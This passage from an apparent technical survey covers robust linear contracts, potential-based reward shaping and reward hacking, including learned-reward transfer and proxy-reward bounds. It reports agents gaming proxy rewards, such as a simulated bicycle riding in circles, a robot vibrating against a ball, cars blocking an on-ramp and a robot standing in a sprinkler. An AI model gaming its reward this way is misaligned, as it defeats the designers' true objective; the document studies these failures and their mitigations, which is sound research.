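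The contract has to pay the agent a share only of output above the lowest possible level. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen give an example in which output is 1 if the agent does nothing and 3 if he works, at a cost to him of 4/3. If the principal pays him a share of total output, she earns at most 1, while the best contract earns her 5/3. Paying him two-thirds of the output above 1 also earns her 5/3, so the loss comes entirely from paying for output that she would have had anyway.

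With several tasks, output has more than two extremes, so *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* uses a different proof. For each choice of effort, it finds the highest expected pay that the contract could provide under any distribution with the right averages. It then picks the effort for which this pay exceeds the agent's cost by the most. A linear contract, possibly with a fixed payment, can induce exactly that effort and never pays less than the original contract. The two contracts lead to the same effort and expected pay under at least one distribution. Since the linear contract's results are the same under every distribution, its guarantee is at least as good as the original's. The proof assumes that the principal has a measure of every task and knows its average for each level of effort, so it doesn't help the school, which had no measure of thinking skills.

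A principal who knows more than this may lose a lot by using linear pay. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen show that if she knows everything and the agent has n actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one. The ratio can be large only if there are many actions and both their costs and their expected outputs vary widely. In *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026), a survey that compares Western and Russian work on incentives, the principal knows the agent's costs and can reimburse them. Paying a single rate per unit costs her twice as much as reimbursement if the agent's cost is proportional to the square of output, and three times as much if it is proportional to the cube.

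### Choosing the share at random

Carroll also proved that for any set of actions the agent might have, some contract would earn the principal strictly more than her guarantee. He suggested that she might therefore do better by choosing a contract at random.

In the example with one known job, suppose she offers a half share with 60 per cent probability and a quarter share otherwise, and the agent sees his share before he acts. If he has a free action with an expected output just above 50, he takes it under either share. She keeps about 25 under the half share and 37.5 under the quarter share, for an average of 30. If his only free action produces almost nothing, he takes it under the quarter share, but under the half share he does the known job and she earns 50. Her average is again 30. No other set of actions leaves her with less, so the mixture guarantees her an average of 30, compared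 with at most 25 from any single contract.

Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, found the best mixture and proved that it contains only linear contracts. Let U(α) be the agent's best gain from a known action under the share α. The best guarantee is the largest value of

U(α) / (−ln(1 − α)).

If α* is the share at which this is largest, the principal should draw the share at random from between 0 and α*, with the probability of a share no higher than α equal to ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − α*). In the example, α* is about 62 per cent, the average share is about 36 per cent, and the guarantee is about 38.2. The proportional improvement is greater when the work costs more. For a job that costs 81, the guarantee rises from 1 to about 4.7, and the ratio of the new guarantee to the old grows without limit as the cost approaches the output.

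Randomising doesn't always help. In the quiet town, the best mixture aimed at getting the salesperson to make calls guarantees about $258, less than the $300 from paying only the salary. But Kambhampati and colleagues give an example in which the best single contract pays nothing and guarantees 1.25, while a mixture guarantees 1.53. The agent also gains from the mixture, because it almost always gives him a positive share.

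The gain disappears if the agent's unknown actions can depend on which contract the principal draws, as Peng and Tang (2024) point out in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*. This could happen if he looked for new shortcuts only after learning his share. An employer who wants to guard against this should use a single share. Offering the agent a menu of contracts does not raise the guarantee in either case.

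### Several agents who cannot affect one another

With more than one agent, it may be best to make each agent's pay depend on a colleague's results, even when neither can affect the other's work. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) gives an example that matches the job above once its amounts are multiplied by 100. Each of two agents has a separate project, worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Hard work costs 25 and always succeeds.

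If the principal pays each agent 50 for his own success, her guarantee is 25 per agent, as before. In the worst case, each agent takes a free action that succeeds slightly more than half the time. If she instead pays each agent 50 only when both projects succeed, an agent whose colleague works hard has the same reason to work as before. But if both take the free action, both projects succeed only about a quarter of the time, so each agent's expected pay is about 12.5 instead of 25. The principal's worst case improves from 25 to 37.5 per agent.

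The example allows only one unknown action. If there may be more, paying only for joint success becomes riskier, because an agent has less reason to work when he expects his colleague to fail. The two may then settle for steadily easier and less productive actions. In the published version, *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents* (Kambhampati, 2024), the principal gives each agent a share of his own output and raises that share when his colleagues do well. If the share and its increase are set correctly, her guarantee is never lower than under the best individual contracts, and it is strictly higher if the agents settle on the equilibrium that is best for her.

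Basing an agent's pay on colleagues' results goes against a standard principle of contract theory, which is to ignore those results if they reveal nothing about the agent's own effort. Rewarding agents for beating their colleagues doesn't help, at least with two identical agents whose projects either succeed or fail. When both slack off, each is more likely to collect a bonus for the other's failure, so the principal pays more when output is low.

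Kambhampati cites records of 3,795 salespeople at one company, 3,287 of whom were paid partly on their group's sales although they worked alone. The formula gave individual sales a weight of 0.7 and group sales 0.3. This scheme fits the theory, but the company may also have wanted salespeople to put pressure on one another.

### Teams whose members can help or harm one another

Dai and Toikka (2017), in *Robust Incentives for Teams*, study a principal who can't rule out that agents affect each other's work. They begin with a tournament in which the agent with the higher output wins a bonus and the two split it if they tie. Each agent might be able to win without effort by undermining a colleague who is doing his normal job, for example by taking credit for that colleague's work. If both do this, the team produces nothing. When agents have this option, the only equilibrium is for both to use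 it, and the principal pays the full bonus for no output, which is worse for her than paying nothing.

The relative linear plan for investment firms also makes agents compete with one another. It works in Lagziel and Lehrer's model because a firm can choose its own assets but can't damage its rival's.

To prevent sabotage, each agent's pay has to rise in proportion to everyone else's. An argument similar to Carroll's then shows that the team's total pay should be a fixed share of the value it produces, divided among the members in fixed proportions. The published paper, *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2022), also shows that a partnership with no outside owner should divide all its profits in fixed shares. Kambhampati's contracts are not linear in the team's output, but he assumes the principal knows that the agents cannot affect one another.

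Fixed shares do not stop agents from relying on others to do the work. Suppose the known job still produces 100 but needs two agents, with costs c₁ and c₂ and shares α₁ and α₂. The first might have a free action that reduces the team's output by almost c₁/α₁. He would take it, because he would save c₁ and lose slightly less than that in pay. The same is true of the second agent, so the guaranteed output is only

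100 − c₁/α₁ − c₂/α₂.

The principal keeps the fraction 1 − α₁ − α₂ of this. If each agent's cost is 12.5, the total cost is 25 and the surplus is 75, as with one agent. But the best shares are now about 35 per cent each, and the guarantee falls from 25 to about 8.6. One agent with a cost of 50 would give the same guarantee.

With a single agent, any known action with a positive surplus was enough to guarantee the principal some profit. Dai and Toikka show that a team has to be more productive than that to guarantee a profit. If each of the two agents has a cost of 25, the job creates a surplus of 50, but no contract guarantees the principal any of it.

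## Extra rewards that are harmless in every environment

A principal who pays a share of output gives up part of that output, but a designer who trains a program can give it as much reward as she likes. If she can measure the true reward, she can use it for training, but the program may learn very slowly. A mouse that earns nothing until it reaches the cheese may wander through a large maze for thousands of episodes before it finds any, and until then no policy looks better than another. Designers therefore often add smaller bonuses for progress. This is called *reward shaping*, a term from psychology, where it means training an animal with small rewards for steps towards a difficult task.

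Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged whatever the transition function.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because on every lap it collected rewards while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

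*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the paper by Ng and his co-authors, gives a small example of the problem. There are four positions in a row. Each move has a reward of −1, and the move from the last position to the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward and a move back then earn a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, a rider that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than one that reaches the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move away from the goal, the round trip has a total reward of −2, the same as before the changes.

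*Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes the same failure in a robot footballer. The robot gets a bonus for touching the ball, so it vibrates against the ball and never tries to score.

### A bonus that always adds up to the same total

A *potential* Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, such as an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the bonus is

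F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the same discount factor as in the return. The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves.

Suppose the mouse has to pass through cells A, B and C to reach the cheese, which ends the episode and earns a true reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9. The designer sets potentials of 0.5 for A, 0.7 for B, 0.9 for C and 0 for the cheese.

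| Move | Bonus | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.13 | 0.130 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.11 | 0.099 |
| C to cheese | 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.90 | −0.729 |
| Total | | −0.500 |

The total is minus the potential of A. It stays the same if the mouse takes a detour, and even if it never reaches the cheese:

| Route | Total bonus | True return | Return with bonus |
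|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the cheese | −0.5 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Back from B to A once, then to the cheese | −0.5 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Back and forth between A and B forever | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

This works because the sum *telescopes*. Each move adds the potential of the state it leads to, and the next move subtracts the same amount, so after T moves only the two ends remain:

total bonus = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

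If the last state has a potential of zero, the total discounted bonus is −Φ(first state). The total is the same in an endless episode if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because the discounted potential of the latest state approaches zero. The agent doesn't choose its first state, so its actions can't change the total.

This calculation doesn't use the transition function, which only affects how likely each path is. The total bonus is the same on every path from a given starting state, so it shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

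Setting the final potential to zero matters because, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, there is no next move to take back the last potential when an episode ends. Suppose the maze also has a door next to A, through which the mouse can leave for no reward. If the designer gives the door a potential of 2, leaving at once earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.3, while going to the cheese earns only 0.31, so the mouse leaves. Giving the cheese the same potential as the door doesn't reliably fix this, because discounting makes an early ending worth more. With a potential of 10 on both, leaving earns 8.5 and going to the cheese earns 7.6.

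*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately uses non-zero final potentials. If reaching a goal is the only source of reward and final potentials are zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, however close the agent came. Non-zero final potentials are meant to speed up learning, but they remove the guarantee that the extra rewards are harmless.

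The theorem does not require the potential to be accurate. The ideal potential for learning is the best return available from each state, which here is 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. With that bonus added, every move towards the cheese scores 0 and the move from B back to A scores -0.171, so the mouse only has to look one move ahead. But these values are right for only one maze, and in another they might send the mouse into dead ends for a long time. Whether a potential speeds up learning therefore depends on the transition function, even though the best policy stays the same under any transition function.

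Training may also fail to find the best policy even when the extra rewards leave that policy unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) cites experiments with neural networks in which adding the same constant to every potential changed how well shaping worked, although in the idealised theory this does not affect the ranking of policies.

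### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any set of states and actions, any discount factor and any bonus that does not come from a potential, there exist a transition function and a true reward for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on selecting data for classifiers, reproduces this result in full. The designer therefore can't rule out harm from such a bonus unless she knows something about the environment or the true reward, though the bonus may still be harmless in some environments, including her own.

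A proof in *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows how to build the harmful environment. Suppose the bonus depends on the action, so that the mouse earns 0.2 more for going from A to B with button 1 than with button 2. Let both buttons always lead from A to B, and let the true reward be 0.1 for pressing button 2 in A and zero for everything else. Button 2 is then better by 0.1, but adding the bonus makes button 1 better by 0.1.

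A bonus that doesn't depend on the action can still add up to different totals on two routes from the same state, as the bicycle bonus did for circling and for riding straight. If the agent can choose between the two routes and the true reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal without the bonus, but only the route with the larger total is optimal with it. If the other route instead earns a small true reward, worth less than the difference between the totals, the bonus leads the agent to choose the wrong route.

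If all routes from each state have the same total discounted bonus, the bonus must come from a potential. The designer can define Φ(s) as minus the total from s. That total equals the bonus for the move to s′ plus γ times the total from s′, so F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The original converse allows for environments in which the mouse can jump between any two cells, but a designer can often rule those out. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential-based bonuses can still be the only safe ones. This is true, for example, when she knows that the mouse moves on a grid and is unsure only about where the walls are and whether it sometimes slips. Their proof requires that wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them.

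More detailed knowledge helps, because a designer who knows the maze exactly can check any bonus against it. Bahrpeyma also reviews methods that correct a bonus during training. One uses the program's estimates of future reward to adjust any bonus that would make a worse action look better. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, this method kept the benefit of exploration bonuses, while earlier corrections based on potentials did no better than no bonus. The method's guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

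### Why the true reward can still vary

The converse resembles the theorem that a universal bonus plan cannot reward a firm for its own results. In both proofs, if the payment depends on behaviour, that dependence leads to the wrong choice in some environment. The closest match is the version of the theorem in which each firm also has a stake in the money it already manages. The stake corresponds to the true reward, and the bonus plan to the added reward. In that version, only a plan whose payments the firm cannot influence is safe in every market.

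A reward function that works in every environment can still depend on behaviour, because only the total of the *added* part must be independent of it. The true reward is correct under every transition function by definition, since the best policy in any environment is the one that collects the most of it. Ng and colleagues note that multiplying it by a positive number is also harmless. So a designer who gives the mouse 1 for the cheese, or 5, or 1 plus a potential-based bonus, has a reward function that works in every maze and depends heavily on what the mouse does. The investor, in contrast, could not pay each firm a share of its earnings, because the payments had a ceiling and the earnings did not.

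The bonuses are also more useful than a constant plan, even though their total is fixed. The mouse receives them one move at a time, so they can help it learn which moves are good long before it finds any cheese.

All of this assumes that the designer has the true reward. If she has only a proxy, a potential-based bonus preserves the best policy for the proxy, including any mistakes the proxy causes.

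### Learned rewards and new transition functions

Sometimes a designer can't write down the true reward but can watch an expert maximise it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from such demonstrations. The designer hopes this reward will still be right where copying the expert's moves would fail. Demonstrations can never single out one reward function, because adding a potential-based bonus leads to the same behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless, though a slightly different kind can cause harm.

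Suppose button 1 takes the mouse from A to B, and button 2 takes it from A to C. The mouse's next move ends the episode. That move earns a reward of 1 from B, where the cheese is, and nothing from C. If B has a potential of 1 and every other state has 0, entering B earns a bonus of 0.9 and leaving B brings a penalty of 1. But a program that learns from demonstrations might give the 0.9 bonus for pressing button 1 instead, since in training the mouse enters B exactly when it presses that button.

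Now suppose someone swaps the buttons. A bonus for entering B still leaves button 2 as the best choice. If the bonus is for pressing button 1, the learned reward now favours the wrong button, even though it was perfect in training. Button 1 earns 0.9 and leads away from the cheese, while button 2 earns nothing at first and then 1 − 1 = 0.

*f-IRL* (2020) calls a learned reward *disentangled* if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every transition function in a given set. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that a learned reward is disentangled from all transition functions if the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, the learned reward produces an optimal policy in training, and the training environment links its states in a suitable way.

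The paper adds that *only* rewards that depend on the state alone are disentangled from all transition functions. Taken literally, this contradicts the shaping theorem, because the true reward plus a bonus for entering B also depends on the next state, yet it keeps the same best policy in every environment. The claim can be right only if it excludes potential-based bonuses. A learned reward restricted to states also can't fully capture a true reward that depends on actions, for instance because some moves use more energy.

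Another approach is to watch experts in more than one environment. In the example, an expert would press button 2 if the buttons were swapped, which rules out the possibility that the reward is for pressing button 1. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which experts who share a reward but face different transition functions reveal that reward up to a constant. A designer can then use the recovered reward to train a policy for any other environment with the same true reward. The paper also proves that the reward can remain ambiguous when some variables change independently of the agent's actions.

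That result assumes complete knowledge of the experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends it to learning from a limited number of demonstrations. Two experts are enough for the reward to transfer to any transition function if the experts' own transition functions are sufficiently different. Under some conditions, one expert is enough for transfer to small changes in the transition function. Because demonstrations are hard to obtain, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides algorithms for choosing which of the available environments to observe the expert in, with bounds on how many demonstrations they need. Results of this kind usually assume that the expert picks better actions more often but not always, so that how much better they are can be inferred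 from how often the expert picks them.

### Shaping in language-model training

Developers often train language models to reason by rewarding only a correct final answer, so the reward gives little information about which steps helped. Several papers from 2026 add rewards for intermediate steps and justify them with the shaping theorem. For a model that writes text, though, whether the theorem applies depends almost entirely on its condition on final states.

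The state here is the text so far, and each action adds to it, so only one sequence of actions leads from the prompt to any given text. A designer can therefore turn any bonus into a potential by starting from zero at the prompt and adding up the bonuses after it, adjusting for discounting. Jenner and colleagues make a similar observation about an abstract environment in which at most one path joins any two states.

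Suppose a model earns 0.1 for every reasoning step that a checker approves, without discounting. The potential is 0.1 times the number of approved steps so far. If the model keeps these bonuses at the end, it can gain by adding approved steps it doesn't need, much as the bicycle gained by circling. To keep the best policy unchanged, the last move has to subtract the total bonus, so a solution with 12 approved steps loses 1.2 when it finishes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each added shaping component is something new for a model to exploit, which is a fair warning about bonuses that aren't subtracted at the end.

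*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies models that act over several turns, lets potentials depend on the whole history of an interaction. It explicitly requires the potentials to be zero when the interaction ends and the bonus to use the same discount factor as the return.

*SHAPE* (2026) rewards progress between segments of a model's reasoning, using a discount factor that depends on length, and reports better results on various benchmarks with fewer tokens. A varying discount factor leaves the total bonus fixed only if the return uses the same one. If the reward for a correct answer has no discount but the bonus uses a factor of 0.9, every extra step at a potential of 0.5 lowers the total by 0.05. A developer may well want this penalty on length, but it can change which policy is best.

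*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains models to write mathematical proofs, using feedback from the proof checker Lean. It describes an ideal potential that rises with each valid step and collapses at the first error. The paper uses this potential as a guide to designing rewards and claims no formal guarantee, partly because the true value of an unfinished proof is unknown. Not knowing that value would not by itself rule out a guarantee, because even an inaccurate potential preserves the best policy if the step rewards are differences in potential and the final potential is zero.

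*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a learned shaping term to a reward model, a program trained on human preferences to score a model's responses. It cites the potential-based form as a way to keep the best policy unchanged. But if a whole response counts as one move, a potential-based bonus is minus the potential of the prompt, which is the same for every response and so cannot help the model choose between them. The theorem therefore does not cover any term that changes how complete responses rank against one another.

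## Proxy rewards that can never mislead

A designer who has only a proxy reward wants to be sure that a program can't get worse at the real task by getting better at earning the proxy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. If even one change does, the proxy is *hackable*. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may give two policies the same expected return when one is truly better.

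The definition covers every pair of policies, including bad ones. This matters because training often stops before reaching the best policy, and designers can't predict which policies it will pass through.

### A robot that cleans three rooms

In their main example, a household robot can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. Suppose the designer rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, this proxy is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one.

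If the designer rewards only cleaning the attic, the proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (true value 2).

A proxy can also be unhackable when it ignores differences in value. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the designer pays 1 for each. This proxy is unhackable because any two rooms are worth more than any one. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

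### What changes when the robot can randomise

The proxy that ignores the kitchen fails once the robot can clean rooms with any probability. A robot that cleans the attic half the time, and no other room, has an expected return of 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The first robot scores higher on the proxy, although its true return is half as large.

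Small errors in the proxy are enough to cause this. Suppose each room is again worth 1, and the designer pays 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and k for the kitchen. Any k from 0 to 2 gives an unhackable proxy if the robot can't randomise, but only k = 1 does if it can. With k = 0.9, for example, a robot that cleans every room half the time could switch to cleaning the attic 69 per cent of the time and the kitchen 30 per cent, without changing how often it cleans the bedroom. Its proxy return would rise by 0.19 − 0.18 = 0.01, while its true return would fall by 0.20 − 0.19 = 0.01.

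The same thing happens in any environment, because return is a weighted sum. For each state s and action a, let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that the policy takes a in s, with later visits discounted. Then

return = sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions,

where R is the reward function. For the robot, the visit counts are simply the probabilities of cleaning each room. A change of policy alters the counts, but the weights stay the same. The true reward and the proxy are therefore two sets of weights on the same counts. If the two weighted sums don't always rise and fall together, some small change in the counts raises one and lowers the other, as in the example with k = 0.9. A policy that gives every action some probability can make any such change, as long as the environment allows those counts at all.

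This implies the theorem. Suppose the true reward doesn't give every policy the same return. Then a proxy that is unhackable over all stochastic policies either gives them all the same return or ranks them exactly as the true reward does. A proxy with the same ranking is a positive multiple of the true reward, apart from added terms that don't affect the ranking, such as potential-based bonuses.

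The paper's abstract states that two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This shorter version omits a case the theorem allows, in which both rank every policy identically. A constant reward is the counterpart of the constant bonus plan, and it can't mislead the program because every policy scores the same under it.

The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, such as those within any fixed margin of the best. It holds for any set that contains some policy together with all sufficiently small variations on it. One other example is the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each state.

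Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable as a stand-in for broad human values. They also think rewards learned from human feedback are almost certainly hackable. They advise developers to use such rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and to check the policy itself before releasing it.

### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues prove that if there are only finitely many policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither indifferent between all policies nor equivalent to the true reward. They find it by gradually turning the true reward into its opposite. Two policies can't swap places in the ranking without first being tied, and with finitely many policies there is a first new tie, before any pair has swapped. The reward function at that point is the proxy.

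For the robot that can't randomise, the designer could lower the kitchen's reward from 1 towards −1 without creating a new tie until it reaches zero, where a clean kitchen and a dirty one score the same. Below zero, the dirty kitchen scores higher. If the robot can randomise, there is no such safe interval, because any reduction, however small, reverses the order of some policies that are very close in value.

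The original theorem required only that at least two policies in the set have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the visit counts must also not all lie on one straight line. If the set contains exactly two policies and the true reward ranks one higher, a proxy can rank the same one higher, rank the other higher or rank them equally. None of these is the intermediate case that the theorem guarantees. The theorem also fails if the robot can clean only the attic and has to do so never, half the time or always. The correction does not affect the other 2022 results.

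The finite case is of limited use for training neural networks. A network usually gives each action a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities in small steps, so the policies that training might reach form a continuous range.

### The right reward with the wrong transition function

Even a designer who has the true reward may train a program in a simulator, or under conditions that later change. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed and varies the transition function, so its version of the problem is the closest to distribution shift. It calls two transition functions *exploitable* if one policy gets more reward than another under the first function and less under the second.

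Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends on a ledge. In training, button 1 is safe, while each press of button 2 has a 1 per cent chance of knocking the mouse off, after which it gets no more reward. In use, the buttons are swapped. With a discount factor of 0.9, always pressing button 1 earns 10 in training but only about 9.2 in use, and always pressing button 2 does the reverse. The reward function is still correct, and a mouse retrained in the new conditions would learn to press button 2, so the mistake is to keep the policy that was better in training.

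The impossibility result has the same form as the one for rewards. If a set contains a policy and all its small variations, any two transition functions either rank the policies in the set identically or are exploitable, unless one of them makes all the policies equally good. As before, the result covers the near-best policies and the nearly deterministic ones.

The proof has to be different, because return is not a weighted sum of the transition probabilities. Return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so it varies very smoothly with them. If some small change of policy raises the return under one transition function and lowers it under the other, there is a reversal. If no such change exists anywhere in a small region, the two returns increase in the same direction throughout that region. Because the functions are so smooth, this agreement must extend beyond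 the region, and the two returns must rank all policies identically. The argument also works for two reward functions, so the 2022 theorem is a special case.

Finite policy sets don't provide the same solution. The paper's counterexample has two states, and the agent is equally likely to start in either. It earns 1 for pressing button 1 in the first state or button 2 in the second. There are three policies: always press the rewarded button, always press the other one, and press button 1 in both states. Whatever the transition function, the first policy earns the maximum, the second earns nothing, and the third earns something in between. Every transition function therefore gives the same ranking, so none can produce the intermediate case, a ranking that differs from the true one without reversing the order of any two policies.

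This counterexample isn't alarming in itself, since even a wildly inaccurate model would rank these three policies correctly. It shows only that the guarantee for rewards has no equivalent for transition functions. But a finite set of policies can still allow reversals, since the example of the mouse on the ledge needs only two. The paper leaves open which finite sets allow the intermediate case.

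### The safe horizon

A reversal matters less if the two policies are almost equally good. The paper therefore also defines a weaker condition, under which a reversal counts only if the policies differ by more than some tolerance ε under both transition functions.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error. This is the most by which it misstates the probability of any set of next states, for any state and action. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes into account, and it is also the highest possible return. No reversal larger than ε can occur if the effective horizon is at most

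H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With an error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, this is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. The tolerance is then one-eleventh of the highest possible return.

| Largest error in a transition probability | Safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 | Highest safe discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 steps | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 33 steps | 0.97 |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 0.99 |

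Planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. The formula can't be improved in the worst case, and the mouse on the ledge is an example. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, the two buttons differ in value by exactly 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same 1 per cent error, they differ by about 50 out of a possible 100.

For most models, the largest actual reversal is smaller than the bound. The paper compares the two for two pairs of exploitable transition functions with three states and a discount factor of 0.9. The largest reversal was 0.66 for one pair, with a bound of 8.79, and 4.35 for the other, with a bound of 8.52. The pair with the larger error had the smaller reversal.

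The formula is least useful when a few things change completely. If someone adds one wall to the mouse's maze, a step that always succeeded now always fails. The largest error is then 1, and the safe horizon is only 2 steps, however accurate the model is everywhere else.

The tolerance also doesn't limit the designer's loss. Two policies may score almost the same in training but differ by more than 1 in use, and this doesn't count as a reversal. The calculation behind the formula limits the loss from using the best policy found in training to 2, not 1.

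### Proxies that are right about ordinary behaviour

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", because it treats a proxy as hackable if the proxy undervalues some wonderful policy, even one that training would never find. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also consider the definition too restrictive. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it matches the true reward under some familiar pattern of behaviour. On an ordinary road, for example, faster traffic usually means shorter journeys.

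They call this familiar behaviour the *base policy*, and require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, across the states and actions it visits. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator that rewarded average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramp, which let cars on the motorway go faster but left those on the ramp stuck.

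Let g be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

(g − √((1 − r²)D)) / r.

D is the *chi-squared divergence*, which measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. If the new policy spends all its time in situations where the base policy spends a fraction p of its time, and visits them in the same proportions as the base policy does, then D = 1/p − 1.

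Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply the worst-case criterion to rewards, much as Carroll applied it to contracts. They look for the policy with the best guarantee against every true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy. This gives a tighter bound on the true gain:

rg − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²).

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation.

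| Share of the base policy's time spent where the new policy goes | D | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Liu and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 1/6 | 5 | −0.43 | −0.40 |
| 1/11 | 10 | −1.12 | −1.00 |

The same gain in proxy reward guarantees an improvement if the new policy stays in fairly common situations, but it may come with a large loss if the policy enters rare ones more often. If the new policy does anything that the base policy never does, neither bound applies, because the correlation doesn't cover those cases.

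Laidlaw and colleagues turned their bound into a training method that rewards the program for the proxy but penalises it for visiting unusual states and actions. They tested the method in five environments:

- **Traffic:** the proxy was average speed and the true reward was shorter journeys.
- **Pandemic:** the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns.
- **Insulin:** the proxy emphasised the cost of treatment over the patient's health.
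- **Language model:** the proxy was a small reward model, and a larger one served as the true reward.
- **Tomatoes:** the proxy also rewarded a watering robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looked watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in each environment's own units. The penalty is based on the chi-squared divergence.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
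|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Policies trained on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy every time, and adding the penalty reversed this. In traffic and insulin, the penalised policies achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement available from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation the figure was only 11 per cent, so avoiding a disaster didn't always bring much benefit. These results are somewhat optimistic because they use the best penalty strength for each environment, which a designer would need the true reward to identify.

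The kind of penalty also matters. Developers of language models usually penalise a policy when its action probabilities differ from the base policy's. In the insulin simulation, the best policy with this penalty scored −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy. Small changes in each dose can add up to very different blood sugar levels, which a penalty on reaching unusual states takes into account.

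Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same five environments and report better worst-case returns than the earlier method, with similar returns under the true reward. They had to choose a value for the correlation, since a designer without the true reward can't measure it. The values that gave the best worst-case returns ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They also found that policies trained with the earlier method still did things the base policy never did, because the network meant to detect unusual behaviour had too little training. Their reported worst-case returns exclude such runs, for which there is no bound.

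### Checking the proxy where training will use it

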